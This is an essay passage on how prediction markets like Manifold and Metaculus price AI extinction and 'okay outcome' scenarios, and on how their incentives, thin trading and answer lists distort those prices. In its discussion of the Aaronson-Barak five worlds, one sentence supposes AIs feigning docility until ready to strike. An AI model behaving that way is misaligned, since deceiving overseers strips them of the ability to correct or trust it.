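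Play-money prices aren't necessarily poor forecasts. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) cites an experiment from more than 20 years ago as proof that such markets don't need real money. But traders in an ordinary play-money market can win or lose, and they soon learn the result. Switching the extinction market to dollars wouldn't help, because traders still couldn't collect their winnings if humanity died out.

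### An opinion poll in mana

Some people think we can learn very little from the price. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that such markets "trade more like opinion polls", because YES holders would be dead if they won and NO holders can get better returns elsewhere. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called many of them "mana-weighted polls". A trader with 100,000 mana can move the price much further than a newcomer with 1,000, whereas an ordinary poll counts everyone equally.

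Others think the bias can't be very large. Since no real money is at stake, most traders probably answer in good faith, and their prices are close to the results of expert surveys.

The second claim depends on which expert estimate we use. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4%, almost the same as the market price. But the median was 5%, and the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 3% for extinction alone. A market price anywhere from 3% to 16% could therefore be described as close to the experts' estimates.

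The price history doesn't support this view much either. If the 25% did come from Manifold, the price was well above all of those figures in 2023 and then roughly halved. The researchers' mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. There are no later survey results to compare with the rest of the price drop.

Public opinion matches the market price a little better. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, while the market price was also falling. Concern then rose again, and by June 2026 the price had risen slightly, to 14%. But three prices over three years are very weak evidence of a link, and both could reflect how much people were talking about AI.

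YES stayed at 12% to 14% after 2023, even though Manifold changed its loan rules during that time. If traders mainly cared about holding shares that could pay out, the price should have kept falling towards zero, so its history is also evidence against the idea that the incentives control it.

The two views are compatible, because people can answer an opinion poll honestly. The market lacks the usual mechanism for correcting mistakes, in which people with better information take mana from everyone else. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* makes a similar criticism of long-term AI extinction markets, and notes that nobody has shown that loans keep Manifold's prices accurate over long periods. The 14% is best read as the opinion of a self-selected group of traders, in which richer traders count for more.

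### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can benefit both sides if the person who expects extinction is paid first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky could enjoy while the world still existed. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

This solves the problem of collecting, but the terms still don't reveal a probability. The bet works like a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Over 13 years, doubling the money is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Whether that is a good deal for the pessimist depends on the interest rate r at which they could otherwise borrow or save. They break even if the chance of doom is

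1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

So a person might accept Yudkowsky's side because they think doom is more likely than not, or because they need a loan. Whoever takes the other side is the lender, and also has to trust the borrower to have the money in 2030.

The method is impractical for bets on extinction by 2100. At 5% interest and a 14% chance of extinction, a fair bet would require the pessimist to repay $43 for every $1 received, and their heirs would have to pay it. It also wouldn't work well in mana, which people can't spend on much except more bets.

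According to Scrooge McDuck, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people who sincerely expect doom should take on debt. McDuck replies that massive borrowing is generally a bad idea even for someone who expects disaster soon, because it leaves them much worse off if they survive. If people who predict doom don't borrow, that is therefore only weak evidence that they don't mean what they say.

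### Working up from smaller disasters

Scrooge McDuck's own solution was to create markets on disasters that most people would survive. These are the prices in April 2025 for AI disasters before 2040, from Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*:

| Deaths, at least | Price |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 25% |
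| 10 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 16% |
| 1 billion | 7% |

McDuck suggests that AI disasters probably follow a power law, as wars and plagues roughly do. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the probability by the same fraction. The price falls from 78% in the first row to 7% in the last over seven tenfold steps, so each step multiplies it by about 0.71. Extending this from 1 billion deaths to 8 billion, another 0.9 of a step, gives about a 5% chance that AI kills everyone before 2040.

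The answer depends on which prices we use. The fall from 16% to 7% in the last step alone would imply about 3%, while the gentler slope between 1 million and 100 million deaths would imply about 10%. Most of that range is below the 12% or 13% given by the extinction markets with later deadlines.

A bigger problem is that extinction may not follow the same curve as smaller disasters. A hostile superintelligence, unlike a plague, might deliberately seek out survivors. According to Scrooge McDuck, some people expect AI to cause only a few deaths at first and then kill everyone at once. If they are right, even a market on a million deaths is mostly a bet on extinction, and YES holders still can't collect. McDuck doubts that the arguments for this pattern outweigh the experience of other disasters. Data on small disasters can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether such data can be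 used to predict extinction.

The markets are also tiny. Only nine people had traded on the one about 10 million deaths. In a similar set for 2029, the price was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000, even though the first outcome can't be more likely than the second.

It is also hard to define an AI disaster. A user asked McDuck whether it would count if a laboratory used AI to design a bioweapon and started a pandemic, and McDuck hadn't decided. Such rules could affect the price a lot. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040* excludes disasters in which AI is only a tool, and its price was 10%, compared with 25% in McDuck's market. However, it had only three traders, so the gap may be mostly due to chance.

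Unlike a market on human extinction, a market on a smaller disaster can still pay out if the disaster happens. If AI kills 1,000 people, the traders who predicted it can collect their winnings, and everyone can see who was right.

### Asking experts afterwards

Another Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, depends on a later judgment of the risk rather than on whether extinction happens. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The price was 38%, with 17 traders.

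Because the market assumes that humanity survives, people who think the risk was high can win their bets if the experts polled agree with them. But those experts will know that the disaster didn't happen, which could make it seem less likely than it was. One commenter expected this hindsight bias to be enormous. Another replied that people have managed to estimate the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without that bias.

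The 38% is well above the 14% in the main market, so the traders apparently don't expect hindsight to bring the answer down very far. The question includes fates worse than extinction, but it also has an earlier deadline, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The long wait may explain more, because few people will tie up mana until 2100 to correct a price that is too high, and a market with 17 traders can easily stay wrong for years. When someone asked how the market should resolve if its creator is dead by then, the answer was that whoever is in charge should run the poll as the creator would have.

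A market that resolves on an upcoming expert survey avoids most of these difficulties. Manifold has one on whether the median for an "extremely bad" outcome in AI Impacts' next survey will be above 5%. In May 2026 its price was 69%, with 49 traders, and whichever side wins can expect to collect within a few years. However, the traders are predicting researchers' survey answers, which are easier to settle than the risk itself. They are also betting that researchers will break their apparent habit of answering 5%.

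## Manifold's markets with many possible futures

A yes-or-no market on extinction groups people who expect a utopia with people who expect AI to fizzle out, since both would bet on NO. Other Manifold markets let traders choose among several futures. In one, *Which AI future will we get?*, "benevolent gods" was at 34% and extinction at 9% when 55 people had traded. Once 69 people had traded, they were at 19% and 30%.

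### Five worlds

The market's five answers come from two computer scientists, Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*. These are their definitions, with the prices at 55 traders:

| World | What happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and, like nuclear power, falls far short of expectations | 0.7% |
| Futurama | AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, stays a tool and does much more good than harm | 38% |
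| AI-Dystopia | AI matters just as much, but brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny, rich elite | 18% |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves, no longer need people and look after them like benevolent gods | 34% |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs become just as powerful but are hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out | 9% |

This list of answers covers more possibilities than the three-answer list discussed earlier, because it includes futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. It still has no answer for a superintelligence that leaves people alone. If none of the five worlds fits, the market's creator will pick the closest one.

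The creator describes the market as "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its own prices as a guide to which answer was right, unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. This makes the market partly circular, because a trader who wants to win should guess what other traders will believe near the end, which may have little to do with what AI does. A commenter on another Manifold market called this kind of trading a "keynesian beauty contest". The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that most other readers would pick.

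### How little it takes to move a price

The prices have changed a lot as more people traded:

| World | 44 traders | 51 traders | 55 traders | 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 18% | 22% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 31% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 23% | 33% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 22% | 16% | 9% | 30% |

Four different futures have led or nearly led at some point. Dystopia was in first place when the Manifold market had 44 traders, but close to last by the time it had 69. Between 51 and 55 traders, the price of a fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% on only about 350 mana of trading, an amount a single newcomer could have traded with their free starting mana. The price of extinction then more than tripled on about 2,200 mana of trading.

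A second market with the same five answers, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, had Singularia at 43% and extinction at 7% after 73 people had traded. A single order for 2,000 mana of shares made up about a fifth of everything traded there. In theory, people could profit from the gaps between the two markets by buying each answer where it is cheaper. But both markets run until 2150, so they might have to wait more than a century to collect.

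Forecasts on Metaculus are steadier. Its question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is about 2050. When 230 people had forecast, the combined forecast was Futurama 27%, dystopia 25%, Singularia 20%, extinction 16.5% and fizzle 12%. After 15 more people had forecast, none of the top three had moved by more than three points. On Manifold, one person with enough mana can set the price, but one forecaster among hundreds can barely shift the combined forecast on Metaculus.

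Steady forecasts can still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) pointed out that Metaculus gave an 11% chance of AI causing extinction by 2050 in the five-worlds question, but only a 1.5% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 when it asked directly. The first figure should be lower than the second, because it covers one cause and a shorter period. The post guessed that different people had answered the two questions.

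That probably explains part of the gap, but a sevenfold difference seems too large to come from the choice of forecasters alone. The list of answer options could explain the rest. With five answers, an equal share is 20%, and giving that share a weight of just over one half in the formula from the first section would turn a private estimate of 1.5% into 11%.

### Where one world ends and another begins

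Aaronson and Barak didn't design their worlds for betting. They assigned no probabilities, focused on extreme cases and thought the real future might be a mixture. They also noted that the same future could be Futurama to some people and a dystopia to others, much as people disagree about the present. So the choice between those two answers depends partly on the values of whoever resolves the market.

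John Preskill, a reader of the original post, asked where a world where everyone becomes a cyborg would belong. Aaronson replied that it could count as Singularia for people who would love to be cyborgs, dystopia for people who would hate it, and Futurama for everyone else.

The date of judging also matters, because one world can turn into another. In the extinction scenario, AIs may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike. Someone judging the Metaculus question in 2050 could therefore choose Futurama even if extinction follows a few years later.

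The markets' short labels also cause problems. In Aaronson and Barak's fizzle scenario, AI still has a significant impact on the world, but the label is "AI tech doesn't have a huge impact". A trader on the second market asked whether it would count as a fizzle if a world war stopped people from building superintelligence. That future has little in common with one where the technology disappoints, but no other answer fits it better.

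### Fifteen ways for things to go well

Eliezer Yudkowsky's contribution is a much longer menu. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* asks what the reason will be, and lists 15 possible explanations plus "something wonderful" that isn't on the list. With 593 traders, these were the leading answers:

| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then training it to be kind | 19% |
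| Progress is gradual enough for people to solve each problem before it becomes deadly | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no listed answer describes well | 16% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 9% |
| People get AI to solve alignment, and it works | 9% |

The question assumes an okay outcome, so these prices don't show how likely one is. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of an okay outcome and someone who gives it a 90% chance could agree on every price.

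The ranking also depends on how Yudkowsky divided up the explanations. In the first, fourth and fifth rows, fairly ordinary methods turn out to be good enough. These three answers total 37%, twice the price of the leader. If he had combined them into one answer, it would have been far ahead of gradual progress, which is now only one point behind the leader.

Yudkowsky also warned traders that splitting good outcomes into 15 stories, while grouping the bad ones together, can make the good ones seem more likely than they are. Tversky and Koehler described this effect. It can't raise the price of an okay outcome here, since nobody is trading on that, but it could make readers more optimistic. One trader replied that reality is even more "disjunctive" than the list, meaning that things could go well in still more ways.

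The list originally had a 17th answer, a joke mocking people who fall for this effect. With 17 answers, an equal share is about 6%. A trader complained that others kept pushing plausible answers below 0.5%, when nearly all of them should be within a factor of ten of 6%. An equal share is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the answers, but it makes every estimate depend on how many answers Yudkowsky happened to write.

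This market has many more traders than the five-worlds market, which should make it harder to move. The answer about simple methods has been fairly steady. It was at 23% when Manifold showed 553 traders, 17% at 559, and between 16% and 19% after that. But an answer in which an AI with strange goals happens to fill the universe with happy life, and spares existing humans, rose from 1.5% at 582 traders to 33% at 585, then was back at 1.3% by 593. Less than 10,000 of the roughly 370,000 mana traded in the market's history can have changed hands during that episode.

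### When users write the answers

Yudkowsky also made a version in which users could add their own explanations. At 349 traders, the three leading answers on Manifold were:

- "We create a truth economy", with a link to a market by a user called Krantz (15%)
- "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" (14%)
- a long jibe about Yudkowsky solving the wrong problem with the wrong methods, and all the mistakes fortunately failing to cancel out (12%)

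Answers that were self-promotion or jokes together had 41% of the probability. The most popular serious explanation, that AIs will be weakly motivated and have fairly humanlike goals, had 9%.

The rules made this cheap. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which describes an older version of the site, anyone could add an answer to such a market by staking some mana on it. A buyer could get a slogan to the top of a page that hundreds of people interested in AI would read. Krantz wrote in the comments on the fixed list that the main purpose of such bets was "to convey information to intelligent people that have an influence over research". Manifold's own FAQ encourages traders to create innovative answers and says that being the first to bet on one usually gives the best odds.

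User-written answers also tend to overlap. One answer in this market was about humanity coordinating to prevent unsafe AI, and another was about an indefinite global moratorium. Nobody ever builds AGI in the second scenario, so that answer can't explain an okay outcome *with* AGI.

Astral Codex Ten described the same problem in *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), with a market on why OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman. Users had added near-duplicate answers such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", which split the probability between them. The market's creator promised to count every true answer as correct, but that rewarded people for writing answers too vague to be wrong.

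The post suggested that creators should instead choose a few mutually exclusive answers, add "Other", and allow no more. The market could become worthless if events move on and every outcome that is still possible falls under "Other". On Yudkowsky's fixed list, the catch-all answer, "something wonderful", has varied between 8% and 16%, so most traders still seem to find their view among the other answers. But the catch-all comes with a warning that its meaning may change if he adds more options. Anyone who bought it because of an unlisted idea could then find that idea covered by a different answer.

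### Betting against an answer

Under the older rules, traders could bet for an answer but not directly against it. An early guide to Manifold says that users bet to increase the probability of the outcomes they find most likely. To bet against one answer out of 17 that seemed absurd, a trader had to buy the other 16. Payouts also depended on later bets, because everyone who backed the winning answer shared a common pool.

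Manifold allowed bets against individual answers in multiple-choice markets created after 14 June 2023. Someone then copied Yudkowsky's list into a new market of this kind. When 13 people had joined, the prices were 20% for a new and safer kind of AI, 10% for gradual progress, and 1% for the joke about falling for long lists. Five of the 17 answers were at 6%.

That 6% probably reflects how Manifold sets starting prices more than anyone's opinion. A user's post on Manifold (2025) explains that a market with three answers starts at 33% each, so one with 17 starts at about 6% each. An answer that nobody has traded stays roughly at that price. This resembles partition dependence, except that the bias is in the starting prices and doesn't require anyone to misjudge the probabilities.

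The site also keeps the total probability of all the answers at 100%. If someone bets the first of three answers down from 33% to 20%, the other two rise to 40% each, even if the trader has no view about either. In a long list, a few people betting against silly answers can therefore make the neglected ones look better supported.

Bets against an answer help correct extreme prices, and Yudkowsky's original market later allowed them too. When the answer about a new kind of AI reached 80%, apparently because Krantz believed in it strongly, another trader offered to bet 10,000 mana against it at that price. By the time the market had 553 traders, the answer had fallen to 12%. The reward is poor when prices are less extreme. Betting against a 14% answer earns 16%, the same as a NO share in the extinction market, but doesn't pay out until 2200.

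### How good is "okay"?

An outcome counts as okay in Yudkowsky's markets only if it has at least 20% of the value of the best possible transition to superintelligence and existing humans avoid death and "any other awful fates". In the ideal case, the AI does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and the value of the result includes the lives of nonhuman beings.

This is a very high bar if the best possible future spreads across the universe. For example, if a superintelligence could fill a billion galaxies with good lives, and value is proportional to the number of galaxies, a paradise covering 100 galaxies would reach only 0.00001% of the maximum and fail the test. A future in which a superintelligence left humans to flourish on Earth and took everything else would also fail.

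People who care about the total number of good lives have a reason to set the threshold this high, because for them losing almost a billion galaxies is a catastrophe, however pleasant the remaining 100 are. But most people would be delighted with 100 galaxies, and grouping that outcome with extinction makes "not okay" sound much worse than it has to be. In the comments, one trader called the threshold "ridiculously, insanely high". Another argued that reaching 20% would be much harder than alignment itself. If so, most of the answers explain the easier part of the problem.

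The threshold also affects individual answers. In one, civilization collapses before anyone builds powerful AGI, and a wiser civilization rises afterwards. Two traders disagreed about whether this future could meet the threshold, but not about AI. One argued that it couldn't, because waiting for a new civilization would put too much of the universe out of reach. The other thought it depended on how well the new civilization could use what the old one had left behind.

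The definition makes sense, but "okay" is a bad name for it. Traders who read only the title probably imagine a future in which people survive and live reasonably well, and no one can tell their bets apart from those of traders who read the rules.

### Alive in 2035

By contrast, the market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 sets a very low bar for a "benign superintelligence". With 28 traders, its probabilities were 33% for "AI winter", 27% for "benign superintelligence", 23% for "other" and 17% for an effective international moratorium. A superintelligence counts as benign whenever living humans coexist with it, so there is no separate answer for one that merely leaves people alone or one that kills millions and then stops. When the creator confirmed this, a trader called it "an incredibly low bar" and joined the market.

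A superintelligence that left humans in peace on Earth and took the rest of the universe would therefore count as "benign" in this market and "not okay" in Yudkowsky's. Two traders who both expected that future could look like an optimist and a pessimist if they bet in different markets.

The creator stretched "AI winter" in a similar way. The original rules describe a slump in which progress slows, the hype collapses and superintelligence is no longer a threat. But the creator later said that the answer also applies if superintelligence is still possible, as long as humanity is alive and there is no significant political restraint on AI. Rapid progress until 2035 that falls just short of superintelligence would then count as an AI winter, so the 33% is not a forecast of a slump.

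These two clarifications leave few outcomes for "other". Its examples include a superintelligence that people keep locked up, which now seems to count as benign, and a nuclear war that halts AI research, which could count as an AI winter. Weaker forms of political restraint still belong under "other", but 23% looks high for what is left. Either the traders thought the remaining outcomes were quite likely, or they were relying on the original descriptions.

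The market also starts from the assumption that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default. Someone who thinks AI was never that dangerous has no answer that fits their view, and under the rules they will probably count as expecting an AI winter.

### When several answers can be true

Survival could have several causes, such as a treaty that slows AI down and research that uses the extra time. Yudkowsky's market can split its payout between answers, but the prices must still add up to 100%, so a higher price for one answer lowers the combined price of the others.

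Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* removed that competition between answers. Users suggested things that might contribute to survival, and experts in 2060 are supposed to grade each one from 0% to 100%. "Superintelligent AI is not developed by 2060" and "Humanity is unable to create a superintelligence before 2060" (despite trying) could both get high grades. If only one answer could be correct, they would split the probability, because the second is one version of the first.

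The creator also tried to avoid tying up people's mana for decades. After about a week of trading, the market closed and everyone got their mana back. If humanity survives, a moderator will restore all the bets in 2060 and the experts' grades will decide who wins. One critic objected that people now lose nothing for bad answers, whereas prices in Yudkowsky's market keep moving, so traders can lose mana on mistakes along the way. The creator wrote that markets like Yudkowsky's mainly show the views of people willing to lock up their mana indefinitely, and of short-term traders betting on other people's opinions.

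Cancelling the bets also replaced the prices with "N/A", so a better source of numbers is Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*. It uses Yudkowsky's definition of "okay" but asks which general features of the world will be part of the reason, and any number of them can be true. Some correspond closely to answers on the fixed list:

| Explanation | Only one reason (593 traders) | Several allowed (25 traders) |
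|---|---|---|
| Slow, gradual progress | 18% | 48% |
| A new kind of AI | 6% | 35% |
| Someone or something slows AI down | about 16% | 52% |

(The 16% adds up the four answers that mention delaying AI, slowing it down or a collapse of civilization.)

A slowdown looks like a minor explanation in the first column but is the favorite in the second. The two results are compatible if traders think a slowdown would help but something else would deserve most of the credit. The 13 prices in the second market add up to about 410%, so on average traders expect about four of the features to be present.

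The starting prices could also explain some of the difference. Answers that don't have to add up to 100% seem to start at 50% each, while answers on a list of 17 that do have to add up to 100% start at 6%. The market with independent answers had only 25 traders, and its three highest prices were still close to 50%, at 52%, 49% and 48%. The software also doesn't correct independent answers that contradict each other. "Brakes hit" was at 52% and "Brakes not hit" at 28%, although the two should add up to 100%.
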